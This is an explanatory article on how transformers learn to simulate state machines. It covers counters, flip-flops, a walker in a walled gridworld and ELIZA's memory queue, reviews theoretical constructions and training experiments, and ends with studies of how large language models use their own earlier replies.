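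The accuracy figures count individual states, not whole sequences. At 99%, a network makes an average of one mistake per sequence of 100 inputs.

Networks also learned without being given the state itself. Liu and colleagues trained some on sequences of 40 inputs and gave them only a partial output at each position, such as whether the walker was at a wall, which bracket was on top of the stack, or which of five objects came first. The best of 25 runs reached at least 99.6% accuracy on every task. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues hid some of the state labels at random. Transformers still learned parity when many labels were missing, but their accuracy on the shuffles of five objects dropped considerably. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, learned both tasks perfectly at every proportion of hidden labels tested.

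These experiments don't show which algorithm the networks use. In the gridworld networks, Liu and colleagues found attention patterns that fit their two-layer construction, but they don't claim that trained networks in general follow the constructions in their proofs.

### Counters of different sizes

Counters are one of the two building blocks, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, larger counters were not always harder for a network to learn. With four layers, the median run scored above 98% for counters modulo 5, 7 and 8, but 85.0% modulo 3, 64.2% modulo 4 and 59.6% modulo 6.

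In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern. They first trained transformers to write out every intermediate state of a machine, then gradually removed these states from the training data until the network had to give the final state directly, a process they call internalisation. Among the counters they tested, those with a prime modulus were the hardest to internalise. They also constructed compact transformers for counting modulo n when n is a product of small prime powers, and conjecture that this explains why prime moduli were harder.

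The idea is plausible because the remainder of a number modulo 12 follows from its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4, so a network could run two small counters in parallel and combine the results. Counters modulo 11 or 13 can't be split this way. The good results for counters modulo 5 and 7 in the earlier experiments don't fit this pattern, but those networks learned from the correct state at every position, whereas the internalised networks eventually learn from only the final state. The size of the representation may matter more when there is less feedback to learn from.

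Tsilivis and colleagues also asked whether an internalised network turns each written step into a layer, and their results suggest that it does not. Networks with four layers could internalise calculations of up to 25 steps, and wide networks succeeded more consistently than deep ones with the same number of parameters. This is what one would expect if the networks learn shortcuts.

### Why counting breaks down

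The parity shortcut is exact in theory, but the trained networks made mistakes when the proportion of 1s changed, perhaps because they had learned the answer separately for each familiar count. This is plausible because the MLP has to learn a function that switches between "even" and "odd" with each additional 1, across the whole range of counts. After 40 inputs, for example, the head's average is 0.5 for 20 ones and 0.525 for 21, and the MLP has to output "even" for the first and "odd" for the second.

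An MLP with the usual kinds of units can only do this piece by piece, which is why the width in the constant-depth theorem includes a term proportional to T. Because a sine wave repeats, units that computed one would make the extra width unnecessary and give the right answer for counts that did not appear in training. A standard MLP has no such unit, so what it learns about counts of 20 and 21 doesn't determine its output for a count of 37.

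Liu and colleagues trained the networks for this test on sequences of 40 inputs, where the final count is usually close to 20. At test time they varied the probability of a 1 from 0.05 to 0.95. At 0.9, the average count is 36, and only about one training sequence in 11 million has a count that high or higher. To check the explanation, they also sorted the test sequences by their number of 1s, and accuracy again fell as the count moved away from 20.

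The simplest version of this account doesn't explain why the networks did worse on low counts than on high ones, even though every training sequence passes through low counts near its beginning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to associate counts with positions. A count of three is common after six inputs but very rare after 40. Accuracy on low counts improved a lot when they randomly shifted the position numbers during training, which supports this explanation. So the networks may rely on a mixture of count and position, which is even further from the parity bit than the count alone.

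Longer sequences make the same problem worse. If a network is trained on sequences of 40 inputs, its training never includes a count above 40, but a random sequence of 128 inputs contains about 64 ones. The position numbers beyond 40 are also new to the network. In tests on lengths up to 128, accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length for both parity and nested brackets. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training exposed the networks to all the positions in the test and improved the results, but didn't make them perfect. Removing position information had a similar effect.

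The LSTM, which doesn't need to compute the total, made no errors in any of these tests. A transformer can get the same benefit by writing out each state and reading it back, but it then loses the speed of the shortcut.

Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same weakness. The more of the written steps a network had internalised, the worse it did on sequences with an unusual total, like those in the parity experiment.

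These failures connect two meanings of "shortcut". In machine learning, the word often refers to a superficial pattern that a model relies on by mistake, but here it only means a solution with few layers. Liu and colleagues point out that a shortcut in their sense may rely on a quantity that isn't part of the machine's state, such as the count. If the training data cover only some values of that quantity, the network learns only part of the solution, and what it learns is also a shortcut in the first sense.

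### Why a one-bit memory can fail

The resettable memory looks easier than the counter because it involves no arithmetic. Its smallest version is the *flip-flop*, which has two states and three inputs. Two inputs write one value each, and the third leaves the state unchanged, so the state is always the last value written. A single attention head can find that value by attending to the most recent write. The only difficulty is attending to the right position.

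A softmax makes this harder than it sounds. Suppose a write gets a score 5 points higher than an input that does nothing. Its weight is then e⁵, or about 148, times as large. One write among 100 such inputs receives about 60% of the attention. Among 1,000, it receives only 13%, and most of what the head returns comes from inputs it should have ignored. With a larger gap between the scores, the problem appears only in longer sequences.

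The head also has to score the latest write above all earlier ones. It could do so by giving later positions higher scores, but this also favours the inputs after the write. If the score rises by one point per position, a do-nothing input 50 positions after the last write has a 50-point advantage, so the write needs a bonus of more than 50 points to score higher. A bonus large enough for every gap in the training data can therefore be too small for a longer gap.

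*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), by the researchers behind the shortcut theory, examines this case. They trained models on sequences of the instructions "write", "read" and "ignore", each followed by a bit. The bit after "read" has to repeat the one after the most recent "write", and the bits after "ignore" are distractions. Transformers learned the rule well but kept making occasional errors, particularly on sequences with a different mix of instructions from the training data. A small LSTM did not have this problem. The researchers called the errors *attention glitches* and traced them to difficulty keeping attention on one position among many distractions.

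Adding examples of the rare kinds of sequence to the training data reduced the errors most. Standard regularisation and penalties that push the network towards sharper attention removed only some of them. The researchers also suggested that such glitches might account for some of the mistakes large language models make when the correct information is in their input.

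## Gridworld: a walker on a line with walls

To simulate a gridworld, a network has to add up moves and find the latest point at which a wall made the earlier moves irrelevant. These are the abilities that proved fragile in parity and the flip-flop. Liu and colleagues designed a two-layer transformer that does both, then looked for the same two stages in networks they had trained.

The machine has S + 1 cells, numbered from 0 at the left wall to S at the right wall. Its moves are

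δ(q, L) = max(q − 1, 0) and δ(q, R) = min(q + 1, S),

where the max and the min keep the walker from leaving the line. The theory also allows a third input that leaves the walker in place, but the training experiments omit it. The walker starts in cell 0.

Now count each R as +1 and each L as −1 and keep a running sum. This sum is where the walker would be if there were no walls. For S = 3 and seven moves it looks like this:

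| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | R | R | R | R | L | L | R |
| Running sum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The sum and the cell agree until step 4, when the right wall blocks the walker but the sum still goes up, so the sum is then one too high. Each blocked move causes another such error, but between blocked moves the sum and the cell change by the same amount. The current cell is therefore the position of the wall the walker last touched, plus the change in the sum since then. Here the walker last touched the right wall at step 4, so it is now in cell 3 + (3 − 4) = 2.

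This looks circular, because finding when the walker was last at a wall seems to require knowing its cell at every step. A shallow network can't work out those cells one move at a time from the beginning.

### Finding the last wall from the sums

The sums alone are enough to find the last wall contact. One can go back from the current step until the sums in that stretch include S + 1 different values. The sum changes by at most one per step, so these values are consecutive and the highest is S above the lowest. The last wall contact is the most recent time in this stretch that the sum was at its highest or lowest value. The walker was at the right wall if the sum was at its highest then, and at the left wall if it was at its lowest.

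In the example, S + 1 is 4. Going back from step 7, the sums are 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, so the stretch reaches back to step 1. The lowest sum is 1, at step 1, and the highest is 4, at step 4. Step 4 is later, so the walker was at the right wall then. The walker need not be at a wall at the earlier step, and here it wasn't, since it was in cell 1.

Liu and colleagues prove the rule by cases, but an imaginary second walker gives a shorter proof. Suppose the stretch begins with the lowest sum. The second walker starts in cell 0 at that point and gets the same moves as the real one. Within the stretch, the sum never falls below its starting value or rises more than S above it, so no wall blocks the second walker. When the sum reaches its highest value, the second walker is in cell S. The real walker started in the same cell or further right, and walkers who get the same moves can't pass each other,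 so the real walker must be in cell S too. From then on they move together, and no wall blocks either of them. If the stretch begins with the highest sum, the same argument works with left and right exchanged.

Once the recent sums have covered S + 1 values, the real walker's position no longer depends on where it was when the stretch began. If left and right are equally likely, this takes S(S + 1)/2 moves on average, which is 6 moves for four cells and 36 for nine.

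The current cell therefore equals the current sum minus the lowest sum in the stretch (3 − 1 = 2 in the example). A network could use this version of the rule without working out which wall the walker touched.

Early in a sequence there may not be S + 1 different sums yet, so the algorithm adds left moves before the first input. These leave the walker where it is, at the left wall, but extend the list of sums. With S = 3 again, the inputs R, L, L, R give the sums 1, 0, −1, 0, which include only three different values. If the added moves bring the sum down through 2 and 1 to 0 before the first input, going back far enough supplies the missing value of 2. The highest sum is then in the added part and the lowest is at step 3. The walker therefore last touched the left wall at step 3, and it is now in cell 0 + (0 − (−1)) = 1. To start the walker in cell 2 instead, one could add two right moves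 after the left moves.

### The construction as a transformer

The first attention layer computes the running sum. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the moves returns their average, so the same sum gives a smaller output later in the sequence. The second layer compares sums from different positions, so they need a common scale. Liu and colleagues provide one by adding a start token that takes the leftover attention. For sequences of up to 100 inputs, every move gets a weight of 1/200 at every position. At step 7, for example, the seven moves together get 7/200 of the weight and the start token gets 193/200. The head's output is therefore always the running sum divided by 200.

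The first MLP computes the cosine and sine of an angle proportional to each sum, which places the sum on a circle. The dot product of two such points is largest when they coincide, so an attention head can use it to match positions with equal sums. If the head rotates its query by a fixed angle, it matches positions whose sum differs from the current one by a fixed amount, for example two higher.

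The second attention layer has 2S + 1 of these heads, one for each difference from −S to +S. Each attends to the latest position whose sum differs from the current one by its particular amount, because later positions get a slightly higher score. For step 7 of the example, where the sum is 3, the seven heads find these positions among the inputs:

| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
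| Latest step with this sum | none | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | none | none |

The second MLP then compares every set of four neighbouring sums that includes the current one, which here means 0–3, 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6. It selects the set whose sums can all be found by going back the fewest steps. In the example this is 1–4, the only set whose sums have all occurred. It then identifies the wall by comparing when the two ends of the set last occurred. The sum was last 4 at step 4 and last 1 at step 1, so the last contact was with the right wall. Only the ends matter, because the sum has to pass through every value in between to reach its current one. Every position in the sequence carries out these steps at the same time.

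Liu and colleagues describe this as a generalisation of an earlier two-layer construction for nested brackets, in which the first layer counts the nesting depth and the second finds the nearest position with a matching depth. Brackets are easier because the depth never falls below zero in a correctly nested string, so the plain count is already right.

"Two layers" refers to the attention layers and understates the network's size. To select the right set, the second MLP must find the smallest of S + 1 numbers. With ordinary units, this requires either depth that grows with the logarithm of S or width that grows exponentially with S, and a standard transformer's MLP has only one hidden layer. Liu and colleagues point out that a pooling operation that returns the minimum directly would remove this requirement.

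The construction also needs very sharp attention. For sequences of 100 inputs, a position with the right sum may outscore one with the wrong sum by only about 0.00006, and the preference for the latest of several right positions is even weaker. The network would have to multiply its scores by about 150,000 for a softmax to turn that 0.00006 gap into 99% of the weight among 100 positions. The proof allows weights that large, but training seems unlikely to produce them. A trained network that used the same idea would probably encode neighbouring sums further apart.

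### Accuracy and a simpler method

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, two layers were enough for nine cells and one was not, which fits a two-stage method. But with four cells, one layer was nearly enough:

| Cells | Layers | Best of 20 runs | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 92.2% | 91.4% |
| 9 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

A network with one attention layer can't first compute the sums and then compare them across positions, so the one-layer networks must have used some other method, perhaps relying mainly on recent moves. Determining the cell takes six moves on average when there are four cells and 36 when there are nine, which would explain why one layer did worse with nine cells. Deeper networks could use the same method for some of their answers, so high accuracy on random moves is not good evidence that they use the two-stage algorithm.

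### The running sum in trained networks

Liu and colleagues found a first-layer head in trained four-layer networks that spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, as a head that adds up moves should. But an untrained head also spreads its attention almost evenly, so the pattern is weak evidence that the head adds up moves unless one knows what it is averaging.

In a related experiment, *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained transformers with one or two layers on random walks over a two-dimensional grid. Each walk had to reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps, and the network predicted the next move from up to seven earlier ones. Attention in the first layer was again almost uniform. The vectors the head added for "left" and "right" pointed in opposite directions, as did those for "up" and "down". Opposite moves therefore cancelled,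 leaving the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps.

Uniform attention alone would not produce this cancellation. If the four moves had unrelated vectors, the average would record how often each one occurred. Two steps left and two right would give a different average from two up and two down, although both walks end where they began. The trained networks learned to ignore this difference.

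The head also added a vector that depended only on the position in the sequence, and the average of these vectors varied roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Later layers therefore had both the average displacement and the number of steps, which together determine the total displacement. Liu and colleagues' construction uses its start token to solve the same problem of scale.

A linear map from three numbers (the two average displacements and the logarithm of the step count) accounted for 86% to 99% of the variance in the residual stream after the first attention layer. This means that little else varies at that stage, whereas an ordinary probe would have shown only that the three numbers can be read from the residual stream.

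The networks also distinguished positions when predicting the next move didn't require it. In one version, obstacles left only "up" and "down" available in three different cells, with the same probabilities in each. The vectors after the first attention layer still differed between the three cells. A gridworld network trained only to report whether the walker is at a wall must similarly distinguish the middle cells from each other.

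All the walks in the two-dimensional experiment went around the obstacles, so the displacement always matched the true position and there was nothing to correct. The experiment therefore supports the first stage of the gridworld construction but doesn't test the second. There were also at most 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves, and the researchers evaluated the networks on all of them, so good performance doesn't show that the networks could handle unfamiliar walks.

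The researchers trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks for comparison. The recurrent networks predicted the next move just as well, and probes could read the coordinates from their internal vectors. However, the coordinates were mixed with other information and did not form a separate stage. So the transformer architecture, more than the task, seems to favour adding up the moves first.

### Heads that attend to walls

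Evidence for the second stage comes from the last layer of Liu and colleagues' four-layer networks. Some heads gave high weight to positions where the walker was at the left wall, and others to those where it was at the right wall. At later positions, these heads gave no weight to anything before the wall contact, as expected if the contact acts as a reset.

However, these heads work somewhat differently from those in the construction. For nine cells, the construction needs 17 heads in its second layer, each tied to a fixed difference between sums. The head that finds the last wall changes from step to step, and only the final MLP determines which one it is. The trained network had eight heads in its last layer, and some of them singled out the walls directly. They could only do this if the vectors entering that layer already contained some information about walls or cells, so the middle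 layers have presumably done part of the job that the construction leaves until the end.

The evidence is also narrow. Liu and colleagues show all the last-layer heads for two randomly chosen sequences, and the bright areas line up with the walls in many heads but not all. They describe the work as preliminary and say they could interpret only a small number of simple models. Attention weights also don't show whether the network's answer depends on these heads' output.

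### A causal test

A follow-up project addressed this last question by training its own transformers on the gridworld and testing them with causal scrubbing, which replaces internal vectors with others that should be equivalent if a hypothesis is correct.

For the gridworld, such a test can separate the running sum from the walker's cell. The earlier example, R, R, R, R, L, L, R, and the sequence R, L, R, R, L, R, R both have seven moves, end in R and add up to 3. But in a four-cell gridworld the first walker ends in cell 2, while the second is never blocked by a wall and ends in cell 3. If the first-layer head supplies only the sum, replacing its output at the last position of the first sequence with its output from the second should leave the answer at 2. If the head supplies the cell, the answer should move towards 3. A similar replacement can test the second stage, using sequences in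 which the last wall contact was at the same step and with the same wall.

The researchers concluded that at least some of their networks implement an algorithm similar to the two-layer construction. Together with the attention patterns, this conclusion makes it likely that some trained transformers add up the moves and then correct the sum at the latest wall. But the researchers also found that internal structure varied dramatically with architecture and training settings, so a gridworld transformer that nobody has examined may use a different algorithm.

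This variation isn't surprising, because there are many ways to get the right answer. A network can locate the last wall, subtract the lowest recent sum, combine the moves in pairs as in a scan, or rely on the last few moves when there are few cells. Training on random sequences can reinforce any of these methods if it is accurate enough, so small differences in the set-up may determine which one a network learns.

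Training was unstable in this project too. The loss sometimes jumped and never recovered, even with a fairly low learning rate. Limiting the size of each update, averaging the weights over time and lowering the learning rate during training all helped. The researchers suspected that one wrong prediction early in a sequence leads to confident errors at every later position, producing an enormous loss. In the two-layer construction, though, a mistake about the last wall would matter only until the walker next touched a wall. If the researchers are right, partly trained networks may therefore work differently from finished ones.

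A network that uses the running sum should also have trouble when most moves go the same way. If 90% of the moves are to the right, the sum is around 80 after 100 moves. In training, with left and right equally likely, it would be between −20 and 20 about 95% of the time after the same number of moves. The network would have to compare sums it has hardly ever seen, much like the parity networks that failed on unusual counts, even though the task looks easier because the walker spends nearly all its time at or near the right wall. A four-cell network that relies only on the last few moves should have far less trouble, so sequences like these could help show which method a network has learned.

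## The memory queue in a network trained on ELIZA

The number of sentences in ELIZA's memory queue rises and falls between two limits, like a position in a one-dimensional gridworld, so a transformer could track it with the two-layer gridworld method. But a chatbot's input also includes its own earlier replies, which show which stored sentences it has already used. Friedman and colleagues described one method that tracks the number of sentences in the queue and another that uses the earlier replies. They then trained transformers on ELIZA conversations and tested which method the networks' behaviour fits.

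### Templates, cycling and memory

ELIZA takes the user's sentence apart and builds a reply from the pieces. Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) gives the example template "0 YOU 0 ME", where each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence "It seems that you hate me" fits this template and splits into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". One of the template's reply rules is "What makes you think I 3 you", where 3 stands for the third part, so ELIZA replies, "What makes you think I hate you".

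In Friedman and colleagues' version, each template has a rank, and ELIZA uses the highest-ranked one that fits. If none fits, it can give a *null reply*, a remark that suits almost anything, such as "Please go on".

Two features make ELIZA's replies depend on more than the latest sentence. One is that it cycles through a list of replies for each template. The first time the user says "sorry", ELIZA asks the user not to apologise. The next three times it gives three other replies, then returns to the first.

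The other feature is the memory queue. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user says early on, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." Many turns later the user says only "Bullies", which fits no template. ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The user had mentioned "my mother" and "my father" in the meantime, but the sentence about the boyfriend was the oldest in the queue.

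The original program brought back a memory only if the match was empty and "a certain counting mechanism" was in a particular state. Weizenbaum did not explain the mechanism further. *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, by Anthony Hay, reports that the original source code, rediscovered in 2020, shows exactly how it worked. Friedman and colleagues leave out the counting condition.

### Two ways to track the queue

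Both methods start by classifying each user input as one that stores a sentence, one that matches no template, or neither. To do this, Friedman and colleagues' construction simulates a small finite automaton for each template. The automaton's state records how much of the template the words so far have matched.

This is not enough to tell when ELIZA will use a memory, because an input without a match removes a sentence from the queue only if the queue isn't empty. The two methods differ in how they determine whether the queue is empty.

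The *gridworld counter* uses only the user's inputs. It treats an input that stores a sentence as one of the walker's two moves and an input without a match as the other. If the counter goes down, ELIZA should recall a sentence. The network then counts how many times the counter has gone down so far and fetches the stored sentence with that number.

The *reply count* also uses ELIZA's replies. Recalls have distinctive wording, so the network can find them with the same template matching it applies to the user's sentences. It counts the stores and the earlier recalls, and if there have been more stores, it fetches the next stored sentence.

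Here is how both methods work when the user stores sentences A and B and then says three things that match no template:

| Turn | User's input | Queue length afterwards | Recalls in earlier replies | ELIZA's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stores A | 1 | 0 | ordinary reply |
| 2 | stores B | 2 | 0 | ordinary reply |
| 3 | no match | 1 | 0 | recalls A |
| 4 | no match | 0 | 1 | recalls B |
| 5 | no match | 0 | 2 | null reply |

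At turn 4, the gridworld counter goes down for the second time, so the network fetches the second sentence, B. The reply count shows two stores and one recall, which also leads the network to fetch B. At turn 5, the counter can't go any lower and the reply count shows as many recalls as stores, so both lead to a null reply.

Counting replies avoids the hardest part of the gridworld problem. An input without a match removes nothing from an empty queue, just as a move into a wall doesn't change the position. The gridworld method has to find the last wall contact to correct for blocked moves. In the conversation, ELIZA's replies already show which inputs removed a sentence, so the number of stores minus the number of recalls always equals the queue length.

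According to Friedman and colleagues, the gridworld counter needs two layers and 2S attention heads for a queue of at most S sentences. The reply count needs fewer heads and works for a queue of any length, but it limits the total number of sentences the network can store during a conversation, because the network has to number them to fetch the right one.

To number items, a head spreads its attention evenly over the c items it has to count, so each item gets a weight of 1/c. An MLP then uses a lookup table to turn this weight into a representation of c. The table has a fixed size, so a network that learned this method would probably fail on counts higher than any in its training data.

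ELIZA might store 50 of a user's sentences over a long conversation and use each one before the next arrives. The queue then never holds more than one sentence, so a very small gridworld counter can track its length. But the network still needs numbers up to 50 to find the latest sentence. Friedman and colleagues mention this limit only for the reply count, but their gridworld version also fetches sentences by number, so it seems to need the same table of numbers.

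With the reply count, the network's mistakes also affect what it does later. If it gave a null reply at turn 3 instead of recalling A, it would recall A at turn 4. With the gridworld counter, it would go on to B and never use A.

### The same choice in cycling

One way a network can cycle through a template's replies is to count how often the template has matched and take the remainder after dividing by the number of replies. With four replies, for example, the sixth match leads to the second reply. Transformers can simulate this kind of counter in one layer, but the count grows with the conversation, and the network has to learn a separate divisor for each number of replies.

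Alternatively, the network can find its most recent reply to the same template and give the next one on the list. This avoids arithmetic on large counts. In terms of the theory of shortcuts, it replaces a counter with a resettable memory. The method fails if the same reply appears twice on the list, because the latest reply then matches two positions. It also fails if the replies are hard to recognise.

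### How the researchers trained the networks

Friedman and colleagues used artificial conversations instead of English ones. Their vocabulary was the 26 lowercase letters, each acting as a word. They generated a script of 32 templates, including one that stored sentences in memory and one for inputs that matched nothing else. Templates had two to four gaps, which they filled with random sequences of up to ten letters.

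The script also had four ways of wording a recall, and this version of ELIZA cycled through them in order. (Weizenbaum's original program chose among its four memory rules when it stored the sentence. He described the choice as random, but Hay reports that in the source code it depended on the last word of the user's input.) The queue never held more than four sentences. To make recalls common enough to learn from, the researchers raised the proportion of turns that stored a sentence or matched nothing.

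The researchers trained the networks from scratch on 100,000 conversations, each up to 512 tokens long, to predict ELIZA's replies but not the user's sentences. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested on another 20,000 conversations. The networks followed the design of GPT-2, with 8 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of width 768, but had no position encodings. Any information about position therefore had to come from the causal mask, which lets each token attend to one more position than the token before it.

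For a queue of four sentences, the gridworld counter needs about eight heads. The networks therefore had enough heads for either method.

### Where the networks made mistakes

The researchers measured whether each full reply was correct and whether its first two words were correct. Each reply rule began with its own pair of words, so the first two words showed which rule the network had selected.

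The networks quickly learned to choose the right rule, and they became nearly perfect at this for every type of turn except null replies. They took longer to learn to complete the reply correctly. By the end of training, their accuracy on full replies was high but not perfect, and it was somewhat lower on later turns and recalls than on the first turn of a conversation.

The network predicts the openings of recalls with good accuracy. The four recall rules take turns, so the right opening depends on how many recalls there have been. To get it right, the network has to detect that a recall is due and track the number of earlier recalls, at least modulo four. Most mistakes in recalls therefore probably come after the opening, when the network has to find the right sentence and copy part of it.

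Copying was difficult in general. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of tokens to copy grew, but only slightly with the number of separate pieces. It also fell as the distance grew between a recall and the stored sentence.

Part of the reason may be how the networks copy. A head can find the next token to copy by position, which requires tracking how far through the sentence the copying has got. Alternatively, an *induction head* finds an earlier place where the last few tokens were the same and copies the token that came next. It can copy the wrong token when the same run of tokens occurs more than once.

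Unless the head restricts its search to the right sentence, matching only two letters could easily take it to the wrong one. With an alphabet of 26 letters, a particular pair has about a 45% chance of appearing at least once in 400 random letters, and a particular run of three has about a 2% chance. More intervening text makes a wrong match more likely.

To study how networks copy, Friedman and colleagues trained some on data with little repetition and tested them on more repetitive data. Accuracy dropped severely, as it would if the networks copied with induction heads. In the last layer, positions preceded by three or more matching tokens also got higher attention scores on average than the correct position did when the tokens before it didn't match. These experiments used single-turn conversations without a queue, so they make it plausible that repeated letters cause mistakes in recalls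 but don't test this directly.

Accuracy on recalls also fell as the number of earlier stores and recalls grew. This fits either method of tracking the queue, since both use a count of recalls to choose a sentence. But a conversation with more stores also contains more sentences that a copying head could confuse, so counting errors may not explain the whole decline.

### Mistakes with an empty queue

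Null replies were the only type of turn on which the networks often chose the wrong rule. The networks made no mistakes on these turns if the user had never stored anything. Accuracy fell as the number of stores increased, which suggested that the networks had trouble detecting when a used queue was empty again.

There is another possible explanation, which Friedman and colleagues explore in an appendix. ELIZA had five null replies and cycled through them, but in these conversations it moved to the next one after every input without a match, including those that led to a recall. The alternative is to move on only after actually giving a null reply. The difference shows up as soon as the queue has been in use:

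| User's input | Cycle advances on every input without a match | Cycle advances only on null replies |
|---|---|---|
| no match | null reply 1 | null reply 1 |
| stores A | ordinary reply | ordinary reply |
| no match | recalls A | recalls A |
| no match | null reply 3 | null reply 2 |

In the middle column, the network needs both the last null reply and the recalls since then to choose the next null reply. In the right-hand column, it needs only the last null reply.

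The researchers trained new networks on conversations that followed the right-hand rule. These networks did better overall, and their accuracy on null replies fell less steeply as the number of stores increased. So at least some of the original mistakes seem to have come from choosing among null replies rather than from misjudging whether the queue was empty. The rest remain unexplained, because the accuracy figures don't show whether a network gave the wrong null reply or tried to recall a sentence.

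Weizenbaum's program was closer to the right-hand rule. For each template, it kept a number recording the last reply it had used, and recalling a memory didn't use one of the null replies.

### Editing the conversation

The gridworld counter and the reply count give the same answer in every conversation that ELIZA could produce. Measuring accuracy on such conversations therefore can't distinguish the two, and training on them can't favour one for being more accurate. To distinguish them, Friedman and colleagues edited the conversations, replacing a recall with a null reply.

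In the example with sentences A and B, the edit would remove the recall of A at turn 3. The predictions for the following turns are then:

| Turn | User's input | Gridworld counter | Reply count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no match | recalls B | recalls A |
| 5 | no match | null reply | recalls B |

At the turn after the edit, the networks almost always behaved as the reply count predicts. With the recall of A removed from the text, they recalled A again, although the user's sentences still implied that it was B's turn.

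A similar edit gave the same result for cycling. Suppose a template has four replies, the network has just given the first, and the researchers replace it with the third. A network that counts matches should give the second reply next time, while one that continues from its last reply should give the fourth. The networks almost always chose the reply after the substituted one, but they often failed to complete it correctly, perhaps because different replies copy different parts of the user's sentence.

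These results rule out the possibility that the network chooses a memory using only the user's sentences. They don't establish every step of the reply count, because other methods that use the replies would produce the same results.

The network might not count the recalls. It could instead find the stored sentence that the most recent recall came from and use the next one. The researchers always edited the most recent recall before the turn they tested, and in that case both methods predict the same reply. Editing an earlier recall would distinguish the two methods. Suppose the user stores A, B and C, and the network has recalled A and then B. If the recall of A is removed from the text, a network that counts recalls should count only one and use B again, while a network that continues from the latest recall should use C.

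The experiment also doesn't show how the network determines whether the queue is empty. At the tested turn, both methods give a sentence to recall and differ only in which one. A network could use a gridworld counter to determine that a recall is due and its earlier replies to select the sentence. Turn 5 in the table above would test this, because the gridworld counter is then at zero but the reply count still leaves a sentence unused.

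### Ordinary replies as memory

Whichever of these methods the networks use, they keep some of the queue's state in the text of the conversation. Each recall shows that one more sentence has been used, and the network can read this on the next turn instead of working everything out again from the user's sentences. Friedman and colleagues compare this with chain of thought, although here the network writes only ELIZA's replies to the user, with no explicit notes about the queue.

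If the network gets its count from earlier replies, it does not need to carry a separate record of the queue from turn to turn. Researchers looking for a state machine inside the network could therefore miss part of the mechanism if they examine only how it processes the user's sentences.

Friedman and colleagues' evidence about the queue comes entirely from the networks' replies. They didn't probe for the queue's length, patch any vectors that might encode it, or trace which attention heads find the earlier recalls. They also didn't test existing chatbots, which are difficult to evaluate on ELIZA's rules without further training.

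### Counters inside other networks

*Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) probed transformers that had learned to predict the next symbol in *counter languages*, and found internal representations that fit a simpler structure, the depth of a stack. The simplest counter language consists of correctly balanced brackets of one type. In others, several types of bracket overlap freely, but each type must balance separately.

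Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, tested whether the networks use their stack representations. Singh trained a probe to read the depth of the stack and then removed the corresponding component from the network's internal vectors. Accuracy collapsed almost completely, so the network probably used the depth, though removing a component can also disrupt a network in other ways. A more specific test would change the encoded depth from, say, two to three and check whether the network predicts one more closing bracket.

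We would learn little about queues even from a perfect result of this kind. With one type of bracket, all the items on the stack are identical, so its depth describes it completely and the order of removal makes no difference. ELIZA's queue has a length too, but the network also has to identify which sentence comes next.

### Queues and earlier replies in large language models

*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) includes questions that test large language models on queues directly. The model is given a list of operations on an empty queue, such as "enqueue 49, dequeue, enqueue 86, enqueue 52", and has to give the final contents, which in this case are 86 and 52. It gets all the operations at once, so it has no earlier replies to use as a record. It has to work out the contents internally or write out intermediate steps, and a correct final answer doesn't show how it tracked them.

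In another experiment, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took real conversations and replaced the assistant's earlier replies with a placeholder, keeping the user's messages. They tested four large models, including GPT-5.2, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. Quality fell only modestly. One reason is that many of the users' messages, an estimated 36.4%, made sense without the earlier conversation.

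When the earlier replies did have an effect, it was sometimes harmful. In one case, a user asked for code using one method of visualising data and then for code using another, and the model carried over a setting that was wrong for the second method. Without the earlier reply in its input, it wrote correct code. Huang and colleagues found such problems in 104 of 729 responses from GPT-5.2, or about 14%. In 96 of these cases, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the original problem disappeared every time. Some of the problems might have disappeared on a rerun anyway, but their disappearance in all 96 cases is strong evidence that the content of the replies mattered, not just their length.

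In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the ELIZA one. They tested five models on tasks including code, mathematics and database queries, in conversations where the user reveals the task bit by bit. They replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", then had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

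The average change was small, but there were large changes in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call functions and fell by 0.133 on code. In a control, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies improved scores by nearly as much on average as the short version (0.068 against 0.069 on the same 264 conversations), so the benefit didn't come simply from having less text.

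The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations. Chance probably accounts for some of the improvements, because the researchers had selected conversations with poor results and tried several replacements in each. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same type of outcome in all three runs, even with settings meant to make the model's output repeatable.

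These experiments show that large models use their earlier replies, but not that they use them to track a state. Replacing a reply with "Acknowledged" can remove facts, partial answers and mistakes together, so the model's new answer can't reveal which of these it had relied on. The ELIZA experiment could distinguish between methods because each would produce a specific sentence.

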